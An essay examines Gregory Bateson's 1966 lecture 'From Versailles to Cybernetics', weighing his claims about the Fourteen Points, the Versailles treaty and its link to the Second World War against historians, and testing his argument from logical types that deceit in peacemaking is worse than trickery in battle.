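# Gregory Bateson's "From Versailles to Cybernetics": betrayed trust and the ethics of cybernetics

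## The lecture, its speaker and his measure of historical importance

"From Versailles to Cybernetics" is a lecture that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson gave on 21 April 1966 at a "Two Worlds Symposium" at Sacramento State College in California. His task was to talk about recent history as it looked to his own generation and to his listeners'. He addressed them as people under twenty-five, so even the oldest had been small children when the Second World War ended. Bateson argued that he had seen only two really important events in his lifetime. One was the making of the Treaty of Versailles, which set the terms of peace with Germany after the First World War. The other was the rise of cybernetics, the study of how organized systems, living or built, regulate themselves through information and feedback. The lecture first appeared in print in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), a collection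 of his essays.

Bateson begins by explaining how he decides which events matter. He then describes the 1919 peace as a fraud. In his account, the Allies offered Germany mild terms in the Fourteen Points, the peace programme US President Woodrow Wilson announced in January 1918, but imposed a harsh treaty after Germany surrendered. He argues that this betrayal demoralized German politics, led to the Second World War and left later generations with a distrust whose origin they did not know. He says cybernetics can help explain why treachery in peacemaking is worse than trickery in battle. The lecture ends with a warning about governments using computers and game theory, the mathematics of choice when each party's result depends on what the others choose, to work out their next move in foreign policy. Bateson feared that this would reinforce the existing rules of international conduct when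 those rules needed changing.

### Bateson and cybernetics

Bateson (1904–1980) was born in England, the son of the geneticist William Bateson, and became an American citizen in 1956. He told the students he was sixty-two, though his birthday was still a few weeks away. He remembered his father reading the Fourteen Points at the breakfast table and expecting a decent peace. He also remembered what his father said when the treaty came out, but declined to repeat it. Bateson's eldest brother, John, had died in the war in 1918. His account of Versailles was therefore partly testimony, with the strengths and weaknesses of a boy's memory of how one English household took the news.

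Bateson's interest in systems grew out of fieldwork. Among the Iatmul people of New Guinea in the 1930s, he noticed that the men showed off partly because the women watched and admired them, and that this display drew the women together as an audience. Each side's behaviour encouraged more of the other's. Bateson named this kind of progressive change "schismogenesis". He called it symmetrical when the parties respond to each other with the same kind of behaviour, as rivals do in an arms race, and complementary when they play unequal parts, as performer and audience do.

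Cybernetics gave him a general vocabulary for such loops. Its central idea is feedback, in which information about a system's results returns to the system and changes what it does next. Feedback can push a system further in the direction it is already moving, as in an arms race, or correct it, as when a person steering a boat sees the bow drift left and turns it back. Bateson represented the social sciences in the core group of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in the United States where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists worked out what these ideas had in common.

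In the lecture Bateson dates the arrival of cybernetics to "approximately" 1946–47. He credits Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a biologist in Vienna; the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, whom he places at Harvard and Princeton; Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories; and Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge. (Wiener actually worked at the nearby Massachusetts Institute of Technology.) They had developed their ideas separately during the war, and Bateson chose the date when those ideas came together. If he had gone by publication, he would have picked 1948, the year of Wiener's book *Cybernetics* and Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The first Macy conference on cybernetics met in March 1946, so the date he gave is also when he became involved.

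Bateson used cybernetics, communication theory, information theory and systems theory as names for one body of thought, because all of them dealt with what sort of thing an organized system is. A specialist would object that Shannon's information theory, for instance, measures how much information a channel can carry and does not require a self-correcting system. This loose usage does little harm to the argument about Versailles, which depends only on the idea of a system that corrects itself around some level.

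### Episodes and settings

Bateson's measure of importance starts from an observation about animals. When someone opens the refrigerator and the cat comes up and makes certain sounds, the owner may correctly guess that it wants milk or liver. In Bateson's view, the cat is asserting a pattern in its relationship with the owner, which in words would be "dependency, dependency, dependency", and the owner has to work out the particular food from that general pattern. He held that all mammals, including people, care far more about where they stand with others in love, hate, respect, dependency and trust than about single episodes.

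He therefore thought that mistakes about the pattern hurt more than mistakes about an episode. People suffer when they trust someone who proves untrustworthy, and also when they distrust someone who proves to have deserved trust. If people suffer most when such expectations prove wrong, then the moments that matter in history are those when the expectations change.

Bateson used a household thermostat to make the difference between an episode and a pattern exact. The lecture gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the dial is set at 20°C, and the switch lights the furnace when the room falls to 19° and cuts it off when the room reaches 21°. On a mild day the furnace runs for a few minutes each hour. Then a cold front arrives and the outdoor temperature drops from 10° to −10°. The house loses heat faster and the furnace runs for much longer, but the room still moves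 between 19° and 21°. If someone then turns the dial to 23° in the same weather, the room begins to move between 22° and 24°, and it will keep doing so whatever the weather until someone changes the dial again.

Weather can change the temperature of a house, but only someone turning the thermostat's dial can change the level around which the temperature varies. Engineers call that level the "bias" of the system, and Bateson used both that term and the plainer word "setting". He described changing it as changing the "attitude" of the system. He also applied the word "attitude" to people, for whom it means the setting of a relationship, such as whether the parties expect trust or deceit from each other.

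At 21° the old setting turns the furnace off, while the new one keeps it burning because the room is now too cold. The same reading produces opposite responses, a point Bateson left implicit. Relationships work in a similar way. A government that expects good faith will take a rival's offer of talks as a chance to settle a quarrel, while one that expects deceit will take it as a trick to gain time. An event that changes such an expectation therefore changes the effect of every later event, which is the best reason for giving it more weight than the others. By contrast, Bateson called the working out of episodes under a single fixed setting "really trivial".

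Bateson's own description of the thermostat reveals a weak point in the analogy. He said that no amount of weather will change the setting, but he had just remarked that after a week in a house that is too cold, the occupant has to move the dial up. So weather does affect the setting, through the person who has been cold. In history, the people who live through the episodes are the same people whose expectations make up the setting, and a long or terrible enough run of episodes may lead them to reset it. Whether a particular war did so is a matter of fact and can't be settled by analogy.

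### The atomic bomb and the Second World War

Many listeners would have named the atomic bomb or the Second World War before either of Bateson's events. He told the students that they might be "surprised or shocked" by the omission, and said he had also left out the car, radio and television. The obvious objection is that his measure excludes such things by definition. If only a change of attitude can make an event important, then no number of deaths or amount of destructive power can do so, which is not what most people mean by importance.

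Bateson answered by treating the war and the bomb as consequences of Versailles. The Second World War followed "fairly directly and inevitably" from the treaty, so in his terms it was weather under a setting that the victors had fixed in 1919. He suggested that the Allies had talked a great deal about "unconditional surrender" perhaps because they could not trust themselves to honour a conditional armistice, and he asked whether Versailles had determined the fate of Hiroshima. This link is less direct than he made it sound, because Japan had been one of the victors in 1919. The distrust must therefore be the Allies' distrust of their own word, not that of the nation they had deceived. He left the link as a question, and it should remain one. A cause is also not automatically more important than its effects, since a war can follow from a treaty and still change what people expect of one another.

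Bateson himself had once thought the bomb would change a great deal. During the war he worked for the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American intelligence agency that preceded the CIA. In *The Birth of Central Intelligence*, the CIA historian Arthur Darling describes a 1945 letter from Bateson to General William Donovan, the head of the OSS, written soon after the United States revealed the weapon. Bateson forecast that the bomb would shift the balance between warlike and peaceful methods of international pressure. He expected it to be powerless against subversion, guerrilla tactics, economic and social manipulation, diplomacy and propaganda, so nations would turn to those indirect methods.

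If that forecast was right, the bomb changed how states habitually dealt with one another, which is very close to what he later called a change of setting. A defender of the lecture could fairly reply that the setting in 1945 was already distrust and that the bomb merely gave states new reasons to act on it by stealth. But Bateson offered no test for telling a new setting from an old one expressed by new means, so the choice of what to leave off the list depends heavily on the judgement of whoever draws it up.

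Cybernetics is also an awkward case. Bateson said openly that he had derived his measure from it and that his thoughts on history were "shaped by events from 1946 and after", so he was using cybernetics to show that cybernetics was important. This circularity does not invalidate his argument, since a good idea may well reveal its own worth, but it adds no independent support. Cybernetics had also not yet changed many attitudes by 1966, so unlike Versailles it is on his list largely for what it might do. He credited it with changing the understanding of what an attitude is, but he had only "a dim hope" that people would use that understanding honestly.

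### Bateson's experience of manipulation

The 1945 letter also shows that Bateson had first-hand knowledge of deceit. He had been thinking about the political use of social science since before the United States entered the war. Virginia Yans-McLaughlin's *Mead, Bateson, and 'Hitler's Peculiar Psychological Makeup'* describes how, in the spring of 1939, he and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, then his wife, returned to New York after almost three years of fieldwork in Bali and New Guinea and began applying anthropology to the crisis in Europe.

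Mead soon had doubts about where this might lead. In a 1942 paper she warned that social scientists who work toward a fixed goal commit themselves to manipulating people, and so to negating democracy. She wanted them to work from values that set a direction and to leave the destination open. In "Social Planning and the Concept of Deutero-Learning", a comment on her paper, Bateson agreed and asked whether the techniques and the right to manipulate people were to be the privilege of "a few planning, goal-oriented, and power-hungry individuals". He also asked whether scientists, now that the techniques existed, would treat people as things "in cold blood". He thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that the war then being fought was ideologically about exactly this question.

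Bateson worried for practical as well as moral reasons. Using a screwdriver once as a wedge does it no harm, but in social manipulation the tools are people, and people learn more than the planner teaches them. He gave the example of a well-meaning planner who trains children to spy on their parents in order to stamp out some tendency that threatens the plan. The children learn to spy, but they also build the experience into their whole view of life, and it affects their attitude to authority from then on. The resulting habit may eventually wreck the plan that the spying was meant to serve. Bateson called this second kind of learning, in which people pick up a general habit of expectation along with a particular lesson, "deutero-learning". He made much the same point in 1966 with the thermostat, since the planner arranges an episode and unintentionally changes a setting.

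Bateson did not think manipulation always defeats itself. He said in a parenthesis that there was unfortunately no reason to expect the Nazi plan to do so, because its makers probably wanted the ugly attitudes as well as the obedience.

Within a few years Bateson was practising what he had warned against. He had been reluctant to join the intelligence services, but war work was common among anthropologists. The anthropologist John Cooper estimated in 1947 that half of all professional anthropologists had worked full time for the government in war-related posts, and another quarter part time. David Price's *Anthropological Intelligence* describes how they gathered military intelligence and looked for social weaknesses in enemy nations. According to antropologi.info, Price says only a few had second thoughts about the ethics of using anthropology in these ways.

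Bateson took part in clandestine missions in South Asia and spent much of the war designing "black" propaganda for radio. Unlike white propaganda, which is open about its source, black propaganda hides who is behind it by giving a false source, often the group it aims to discredit. For this work he drew on schismogenesis, an idea he had used as an anthropologist to describe how relations between groups break down. He used it for the OSS to set enemy fighters against one another.

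In a position paper dated 15 November 1944 and addressed to Dillon Ripley, an ornithologist then serving in the OSS, Bateson outlined how American agencies could keep gathering intelligence in India after the war and help maintain colonial order there. The CIA released the paper in 1994 under the Freedom of Information Act, and Price has studied it in detail. Wartime necessity may excuse the radio broadcasts, but it is a much weaker excuse for this paper, because defeating Japan did not require Americans to keep Indians under colonial rule. In his letter to Donovan, Bateson also looked beyond the war. According to Darling, he wanted a permanent agency under the State Department that would combine clandestine operations, economic controls and psychological pressure.

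After the war Bateson turned against such work. Price sees this as a return to an earlier, generally negative view of applied anthropology, and thinks Bateson's years in the OSS partly explain it. Bateson left the OSS upset, and he and Mead disagreed over whether science should serve social planning or only help people understand. The lecture echoes that disagreement when Bateson says that George Creel, the American propaganda chief whom he blames for the Fourteen Points, was an applied scientist "before the science was ripe to be applied". Bateson did not tell the students that he had once done similar work himself.

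## Versailles as a broken promise, and what historians say

*From Versailles to Cybernetics* begins its account of the treaty with Creel, who ran the Committee on Public Information, the American government's wartime publicity agency. In Bateson's version, Creel sees that Germany is losing and guesses that it will surrender if the Allies offer soft terms. He draws up fourteen and passes them to Wilson, whom Bateson calls an "almost pathologically honest man" and therefore considers the ideal person to carry a deceptive message.

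Bateson claims that the Americans devised the Fourteen Points to bring about a surrender, that Germany relied on them when it surrendered, that the treaty broke them, and that the breach led to the next war. He was mostly wrong about where the Points came from, but there was a promise, and the treaty broke parts of it. His claim that war followed "fairly directly and inevitably" is much harder to defend.

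### Who wrote the Fourteen Points

Bateson had some reason to name Creel. At the start of January 1918 Edgar Sisson, the committee's representative in Petrograd, sent Creel a cable, which the State Department has published as *Cablegram From the Committee on Public Information Commissioner in St. Petersburg (Sisson)*. Sisson wanted the President to restate America's war aims in a thousand words or less, in "short almost placard paragraphs". He could then get the text "fed into Germany in great quantities" and use a Russian version in the army. He wanted ordinary Russians and Germans to feel that Wilson was talking to them. The cable is stamped 4 January, and Wilson addressed Congress on 8 January. Creel later wrote that he "went at once to the President", who made the speech "after some urging".

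Even Creel claimed only to have urged Wilson to speak. Colonel Edward House, Wilson's closest adviser, described the drafting in his diary on 9 January without mentioning Creel. Work on the terms had started before the cable arrived. The Inquiry, a group of experts preparing for the peace on Wilson's behalf, submitted a memorandum on war aims and peace terms on 22 December 1917, according to the State Department's *List of Papers*. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Wilson’s Fourteen Points* credits Wilson with the diplomatic points and the journalist Walter Lippmann, the Inquiry's secretary, with drafting the territorial ones alongside three colleagues. The historian Gil Troy (2018) writes in *The Colonel Who Plotted the 14 Points of World Peace* that House helped to draft the speech. Sisson's request may have influenced the speech's timing or its short numbered paragraphs, but the substance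 came from elsewhere.

Bateson was also wrong that Germany was "rather obviously losing" in January 1918. Russia was dropping out of the war, and Germany was about to launch a series of attacks in the west that lasted from March to June. Alan Sharp, in the encyclopedia *1914-1918-Online*, dates the decisive turn to August. Wilson had other reasons to speak in January, because German and Russian negotiators were meeting at Brest-Litovsk and Lenin had a rival programme for the postwar world. *Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points, 1918*, a teaching guide from the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations, suggests that Wilson had to act quickly or let Lenin eclipse him. Bateson conflated January, when Wilson announced the Points, with October, when a losing Germany took them up.

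The terms were also less soft than he remembered. Germany had to return Alsace-Lorraine to France, restore Belgium, and accept an independent Poland with access to the sea. The words Bateson quoted, "no annexations, no contributions, no punitive damages", come from a later speech, which Wilson made on 11 February. Germany took nine months to accept the Points, so if they were bait, they worked slowly.

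Bateson's argument does not depend on a plot to deceive the Germans. A promise that Wilson made in good faith and then failed to keep is still a broken promise, and the Germans had no way to tell whether he had meant to keep it.

### The pre-armistice agreement

On 5 October 1918 the German chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, asked Wilson to arrange an armistice and accepted the Fourteen Points and Wilson's later speeches as "a basis for the peace negotiations". The international lawyer Dino Kritsiotis, in *Fourteen ways of looking back at the Treaty of Versailles*, describes the notes that followed. Wilson asked on 8 October whether Germany accepted the terms themselves, so that the two sides would only have to discuss how to apply them. Germany said yes on 12 October. Wilson then insisted that military advisers set the armistice conditions and that those conditions preserve the Allies' military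 supremacy. On 23 October he told Germany that he had sent the correspondence to the Allied governments.

Those governments had never agreed to the Points. Sharp quotes Clemenceau, the French prime minister, asking David Lloyd George, his British counterpart, whether Wilson had ever consulted him about them. Lloyd George replied that he hadn't been asked either. Wilson had sent House to Europe with a free hand to settle the matter. In American Heritage's *Memorandum January 5 1938*, House recalled "great difficulties on the part of the Allies".

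The Allies eventually agreed to make peace on Wilson's terms, with two reservations. They kept complete freedom to decide what "freedom of the seas" meant. They also took the "restoration" of invaded territory to mean that Germany would pay for all the damage its aggression had done to Allied civilians and their property. The American secretary of state, Robert Lansing, sent this reply to Germany on 5 November, completing the exchange of notes known as the pre-armistice agreement. The armistice followed on 11 November.

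The economist John Maynard Keynes, who represented the British Treasury at the peace conference and resigned over the terms, had no doubt that the agreement was binding. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, Keynes (1919) wrote that the enemy had laid down his arms "in reliance on a solemn compact". The German delegation had taken the same view in May 1919, when it called the notes a binding *pactum de contrahendo*, an agreement that fixes the basis of a later one.

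Kritsiotis doubts that all of the Points could be legally binding. The demand that Germany evacuate Belgium was definite enough. But Wilson wanted trade barriers removed only "so far as possible", and he ended the Point on Russia by calling other nations' conduct towards it an "acid test of their good will". In February 1918 he told Congress that the American proposals were a "provisional sketch".

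The two sides may not have accepted the same terms. In late October House sent Lansing a commentary on the Points that two of his colleagues had prepared. According to the commentary, "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" still allowed confidential negotiations, freedom of the seas did not rule out blockades, and the impartial settlement of "all colonial claims" applied only to claims created by the war, chiefly those over Germany's colonies. Harold Nicolson, a British diplomat at the conference, later suspected that the Allies had accepted the Points as House interpreted them, while the Germans had accepted them as written. Nicolson did not hear of the commentary until many years afterwards.

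House's commentary supports Bateson's case more than anything about Creel does. Bateson did not need a legally enforceable contract to show that the Germans had good reason to expect a certain kind of peace. If one side held a private interpretation of the terms, that comes close to the deceit he had in mind, although Nicolson blamed the confusion on haste. The historian John Milton Cooper (2020), in *The Peace that Failed*, calls the agreement "a masterpiece of creative misunderstandings".

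It's less clear that the terms caused the surrender. By October the German army had suffered huge losses and thousands of desertions, and Germany's allies were giving up one after another. According to Lloyd George's memoirs, the German delegates told Marshal Foch, the Allied commander, "We cannot continue the conflict". The Points do explain why Germany approached Wilson first, and they may have helped it to stop fighting when it did. Cooper argues that the armistice shortened the war by at least several months and spared hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions, from an invasion of Germany in 1919. If the promise did help to end the war, Bateson badly underestimated its effect when he allowed only that Creel's "little operation" might have saved "a few thousand American lives".

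### How the treaty broke the promise

The Germans received the draft treaty on 7 May 1919 and replied on 29 May with about a hundred pages of objections. The main charges in that reply and in Keynes's book were these:

| What Wilson or the Allies had said | What the treaty did |
|---|---|
| Colonial claims would get an "absolutely impartial" settlement | Germany gave up all its colonies without a hearing |
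| Peoples would live only under governments they consented to | Austria could not unite with Germany unless the Council of the League of Nations agreed unanimously |
| Poland would contain "indisputably Polish populations" and have secure access to the sea | Danzig, a German city, became a "Free City" inside the Polish customs frontier, and Poland ran its foreign relations |
| Germany would pay for damage to civilians and their property | Germany also became liable for pensions and allowances to Allied servicemen and their families |
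| A general association of nations would protect great and small states alike | The League's founders left Germany off the list of states they invited to join |

Some of these charges are stronger than others. The Allies could not have kept their whole promise over Danzig, because the obvious port for Poland had a German population. Alsace-Lorraine was a heavy loss, but Wilson had already announced it in the Fourteen Points.

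Pensions are the clearest breach, because the Allies had limited the claim to civilian damage. Lloyd George and Clemenceau now wanted full compensation for the war. Wilson resisted, but eventually accepted the argument that servicemen were merely civilians in uniform. When an American adviser told him there was no logic in it, he replied, "Logic! I don't give a damn for logic," according to a mid-1940s essay in the *Virginia Quarterly Review*.

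The breach cost Germany less than it appeared to. Sharp explains that including pensions nearly doubled Germany's liability in theory, but that most of the final demand of £6.6 billion was there to impress Allied voters. More than £4 billion of it was in "C bonds", which nobody believed Germany would ever pay. The real debt was about £2.5 billion, which British and American experts thought Germany could afford. This is a good defence of the treaty's economics, but it does little to defend the Allies' honesty, since they seemed to Germans to have gone back on their word and had left their own voters expecting money that would never arrive.

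The committees that drafted the terms assumed that negotiations with Germany would follow, so they asked for the maximum to leave room for concessions. The Allies then decided not to negotiate face to face, and many of the opening demands went into the treaty unaltered. Nicolson was certain that many of its "less reasonable clauses" would never have been included if the drafters had known this from the start. The Germans could only object in writing, and on 22 June the Allies gave them twenty-four hours to agree to sign or face war. Bateson's word "sellout" fairly describes how this looked from Berlin, but it suggests more planning than there was.

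### The blockade and the war cemeteries

Two details in the lecture make the Allies look worse than the evidence supports. Bateson said that they, and the British especially, kept up the blockade so that "for another year" the Germans continued to starve. The blockade lasted another eight months. Alan Kramer (2020), in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*, writes that the Allies maintained it to prevent Germany from resuming the fighting, relaxed it in March 1919 to let in relief supplies, and lifted it in July. By the end of June Germany had imported about 346,000 tons of grain, flour and fodder.

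N. P. Howard, in *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany*, calculates that there were 245,299 more civilian deaths in those months than the 1913 rate would have produced. But 40 per cent of them came in November 1918, too soon for the decision to prolong the blockade to explain most of that month's deaths, and influenza was killing people too. Howard cites estimates of German influenza deaths ranging from about 10,000 to 209,000, so the share due to hunger is very uncertain. Kramer accepts that working-class families in the cities suffered famine conditions for many months, but puts much of the blame on Germany itself, where the army was holding one and a half million tons of food and farmers and large companies were hoarding more.

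Keeping the blockade did not break the pre-armistice agreement either. The Allies had reserved their position on the freedom of the seas, and the blockade's continuation was an open term of the armistice. After the German delegates protested, the Allies added that they "contemplate" supplying Germany with whatever food proved necessary. They then took four months to ease the restrictions. The Germans could fairly resent this cruel delay, but it was not the secret reversal on which Bateson's account depends.

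Bateson also said that whenever President Wilson began to wonder about his Fourteen Points, the other leaders took him to see war cemeteries, to shame him for feeling no anger towards Germany. But according to the essay in VQR, Wilson shocked many Americans by avoiding the French battlefields, because he did not want emotion to blur his judgement. He did speak at the American cemetery at Suresnes, outside Paris, on 30 May 1919, but the Germans had received the draft treaty three weeks earlier.

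Bateson recommended Keynes's description of the conference and borrowed his word "bamboozle", but Keynes's account is subtler than Bateson's. Keynes's Wilson arrives with no detailed plan, works from French and British drafts, thinks too slowly to keep up with the other negotiators, and fears being called pro-German. He also wants the League of Nations badly enough to make concessions for it. Once he starts to give way, his conscience makes matters worse. He can agree only to what is "just and right", so his colleagues word each demand to seem consistent with the Fourteen Points, and he believes them. When Lloyd George tries to soften the treaty at the last moment, Wilson refuses, because he cannot admit that he has abandoned anything.

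If Keynes was right, Wilson's honesty helped produce the treaty's dishonest language, which would have suited Bateson's argument much better than the cemeteries story. But later writers doubt Keynes's portrait of Wilson. Sharp considers it neither true nor a full account of how the Allies reached the settlement. VQR presents a Wilson who learned to compromise and was never especially gentle with Germany. He admitted the terms were hard and said, "But the Germans earned that." On this view, nobody had to trick him. He had promised a just peace and thought justice included punishment, while many Germans had heard a promise of leniency.

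### From the treaty to the Second World War

The case against Bateson's last claim draws heavily on the historian Sally Marks, whose 2013 article *Mistakes and Myths* summed up decades of her work. William Keylor (2013) sets out her argument with approval in *The Demonization of Versailles*. Germany lost 13 per cent of its territory and 10 per cent of its population, but many of the people in the lost lands were French, Walloon, Danish or Polish. Germany had taken far more from Russia at Brest-Litovsk. It could also have paid the reparations. France, with a much smaller economy, had paid nearly as much in two years after its defeat in 1871 as Germany paid between 1919 and 1932. German taxes were low, and German industry had escaped the destruction that France and Belgium suffered. Sharp puts Germany's total payments at about £1.1 billion and its foreign loans between 1924 and 1930 at about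 £1.27 billion, most of which Hitler refused to repay.

Other historians still fault the treaty. Norman Graebner and Edward Bennett, in *The Versailles Treaty and Its Legacy* (2011), argue that it sowed the seeds of the collapse that followed. Patrick Cohrs, in *The Unfinished Peace after World War I* (2006), refers to "the ill-founded peace of 1919". Marks complained that Graebner and Bennett relied on very old studies, and that Cohrs's basic grievance was that "the loser was not treated as a victor". Keylor shares her impatience, but he is hardly a neutral judge, because he took part in the 1994 conference that he credits with unveiling the new consensus. Even the treaty's critics support Bateson's argument only in part, since a badly made peace does not necessarily make another war inevitable.

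Too much happened between the treaty and the Second World War for one to have led "inevitably" to the other. The United States refused to ratify the treaty, Britain and France disagreed over how to enforce it, and the Depression cut off American loans. Following the historian Margaret MacMillan, Cooper blames a failure of will after 1919 more than anything the leaders did in Paris. He adds that the settlement after 1945 was harsher, yet it lasted.

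That comparison weakens the idea that harsh terms cause wars, but Bateson's complaint was about broken terms. In 1945 the Allies had no comparable promise to break, because they had demanded unconditional surrender. His theory is consistent with the longer peace, but so are several others. The Cold War and nuclear weapons gave governments strong reasons not to fight, whether or not they trusted each other.

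Marks's most awkward point for Bateson is that Germany's leaders taught the public to see the peace as unjust. The Allies had let the defeated army march home in formation, and many Germans never accepted that it had lost. During the 1920s officials spread the story of a "war guilt clause", though the treaty article they meant does not contain the word "guilt". If this is right, a good deal of the sense of betrayal came from German propaganda and from Allied carelessness about making the defeat plain, and Bateson blamed the wrong people for much of it.

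This also partly supports Bateson's argument. He measures importance by what people come to expect of one another, and a nation that believes it has been cheated will act on that belief even if the terms were bearable. The propagandists also had real grounds for complaint, since they could contrast the note of 5 November 1918 with the later bill for pensions. Cooper thinks the terms were not very onerous, but he notes that Hitler and the Nazis regularly invoked the "betrayals" of the conference. He also describes a kind of buyers' remorse among the victors, which contributed to appeasement in Britain and isolationism in the United States. Bateson said little about that route to war, but it may be the best evidence for his view that the treaty demoralized both sides, since people who doubt the justice of a peace are less willing to fight for it.

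It is uncertain whether an honest treaty would have changed much. Sharp thinks it arguable that Germany would have rejected any peace that treated it as beaten, because in November 1918 it had won in the east and its troops were still on French and Belgian soil. Cooper believes the Germans' real grievance was losing the war. However, the German delegation was already accusing the Allies of breaking their promises in May 1919, before the propaganda of the 1920s. That accusation may have been a negotiating tactic, since the same delegation also claimed that Germany should keep its colonies for the good of the people who lived in them.

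## Why deceit in peacemaking does lasting harm

Armies often deceive each other, and few people think less of a general for a successful feint. To show that Versailles was one of the great betrayals of his civilization, Bateson had to explain why a false promise of peace is worse than a false attack, and he took his explanation from mathematical logic.

### Logical types

Bertrand Russell first described the theory of logical types in 1908. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of types* (1998), he wanted a logical framework for mathematics that would avoid certain paradoxes. One of these concerns classes that are not members of themselves, such as the class of chairs, which is not itself a chair. If the class of all such classes is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Russell blocked this paradox with a rule that a class is always of a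 higher logical type than its members, so no class can contain itself.

Bateson extended this rule from classes to messages. "Let's play chess" is a message about a game rather than a move in it, and "Let's make peace on such and such terms" is likewise a message about a war rather than a move in it. He thought animals also used such messages. Stephen Nachmanovitch (2009), in *This is Play*, gives the example of a dog that runs up and puts its teeth on someone's arm while wagging its tail. The wagging is a message about the bite, and a person who understands it knows that the dog is playing.

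Bateson concluded that treachery in peacemaking is worse than trickery in battle. He allowed that all may be fair within love and war, but an offer of peace stands outside the war, so "the ethics are a little different". He told the students that people had felt this for centuries and that the principle now had "rigorous theoretical and scientific support".

Bateson was right that this distinction is centuries old. Grotius, in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), separated what is allowable in war "simply in itself" from what an earlier promise rules out. The Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek came closer to Bateson's argument in 1737. He thought it lawful to poison an enemy or kill an unarmed one, but he drew the line at breaking a promise. The legal scholar Sean Watts, in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014), quotes him as saying that "every species of deceit is lawful, perfidy only excepted".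 Bynkershoek reasoned that enemies who make a promise are not enemies as far as that promise is concerned.

### Does the theory support the moral rule?

Strictly speaking, Bateson's chess example has little to do with Russell's theory. An invitation to play is a statement about an activity, not a class with chess moves as its members, and people can tell a statement from what it is about without any theory of classes. Bateson knew he was stretching the idea. In a 1964 essay, he called the likeness between logic and behaviour a "partial but important analogy", and pointed out that a computer given a paradox oscillates rather than vanishing.

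Bateson had evidence that levels matter in behaviour. A rat that has a bad experience with a strange object learns to avoid it but doesn't give up exploring, because the purpose of exploration is to find out which objects are dangerous. Punishment can stop a single act without weakening the general habit behind it. This is a real finding about learning, but it has no moral content.

Nachmanovitch, an admirer of Bateson, doubts that the levels stay as separate as Russell's theory requires. In ordinary life, messages about what is going on get tangled up with what is going on, and he suggests that "pretzels" may be a more accurate word than "levels". When people argue over whether a remark was a joke, for instance, the argument becomes part of the quarrel. Bateson answered this sort of criticism by comparing his simple cases to Newton's free-falling body, a fiction around which a theory could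 form. That is a fair defence of the theory as a starting point, but it is less help to someone using the theory to tell right from wrong in an actual negotiation. In October 1918, for example, the terms of the armistice were also a military question, since Wilson insisted that they preserve the Allies' supremacy.

Even where the levels are clear, deceit on the higher one is not necessarily worse. A man who proposes a game of chess and never turns up has lied about the game, but he does less harm than one who cheats during a game played for money. A government that exaggerates enemy losses in a newspaper is lying about the war, and hardly anyone would call that worse than an ambush. The distinction does remove an excuse, because if the rule that all is fair applies only inside a war, nobody can use it to justify a lie about ending the war. Ordinary standards of honesty apply to that lie,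 though how wrong it is remains to be settled.

Bateson also needed the premise, which he didn't state, that an offer to end a conflict works only if the other side can believe it. Suppose, for illustration, that accepting an honest offer would leave a government 10 units better off than fighting on, and that accepting a false one would leave it 30 units worse off because it has laid down its arms. If the government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the offer is honest, the expected gain from accepting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it should accept. If a past betrayal has lowered that chance to 70 per cent, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so it should fight on. It will then turn down honest offers as well as false ones, and both sides lose a way to end the conflict.

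A feint does not do this kind of damage. The commander who falls for one will be more careful next time, but neither side was relying on the other's feints to end the war.

This premise is a factual claim, and researchers could measure how quickly confidence falls after a betrayal and how far it recovers. To draw a moral conclusion from it, we must also judge that people ought to keep a way of ending wars open, and that this matters more than whatever the deceiver gains. Almost everyone would accept the first judgement. The second is much harder, because a false offer might end a massacre tomorrow but make some later war longer. Research can help us estimate both effects, but deciding how to weigh them is a moral judgement. Bateson's claim that "we can sometimes know right from wrong" was therefore too strong. He had found a good reason for an old moral rule, but he hadn't established the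 rule scientifically.

### Kant and the law of war

Kant had already stated the missing premise in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He proposed, as his sixth preliminary article, that no state at war should commit acts that would make mutual confidence impossible in the later peace, such as using assassins and poisoners, breaching surrender terms, or inciting treason. He argued that without some remaining trust in the enemy's character, nobody could conclude a peace and the war would become one of extermination. He also thought that such methods would continue into peacetime, because a state that employs spies, for example, encourages a lasting kind of dishonesty.

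Kant gives the reason Bateson needed, but it leads to a different rule. Kant forbids poisoning an enemy, even though it is a move within the war, because it damages trust. Bateson's own war work included secret radio propaganda that set enemy fighters against one another, which comes close to incitement to treason. It would count as a trick of battle under the lecture's rule, but Kant's might well forbid it. Kant's rule seems better because it depends directly on whether an act will make peace harder to conclude.

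In another of his articles, Kant refused to count a treaty as valid if a party secretly kept back grounds for a future war, because such a treaty is only a truce. This complicates the idea that peace offers stand outside the war, since on this view a dishonest peace was part of the war all along. Once an enemy has used a peace offer as a weapon, the other side has reason to treat the next offer as one too.

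Modern law also protects certain dealings between enemies. The U.S. Army's 1956 field manual, FM 27-10, stated that enemies need some "nonhostile relations", such as armistices and safe-conducts, both to wage war and to end it. *Treachery and Perfidy*, an army training text that draws on the manual, reports the American view that falsely announcing an armistice to the enemy is treacherous. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines perfidy as inviting an enemy to trust in the protection of the laws of war, intending to betray that trust. Its examples include pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a flag of truce.

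This fits Bateson's argument, but the law prohibits a narrower range of deceit than he condemned. The lawyer Davit Khachatryan explains the difference in the Lieber Institute's *The Tin Can Ruse* (2026) with a story from the First World War that may not be true. Allied soldiers throw tins of meat into a German trench. When the Germans eat the meat and call for more, the soldiers throw a live grenade. Khachatryan concludes that the trick was lawful under the 1907 Hague Regulations and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions because the Germans were relying on their experience of the tins, not on any legal protection.

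Bateson's theory would probably count the tins as deceit in peacemaking. They signalled that what was coming over was not an attack, much as the dog's wagging tail signals that it won't bite. The next group of Germans to receive a gift would have good reason to distrust it and throw it back.

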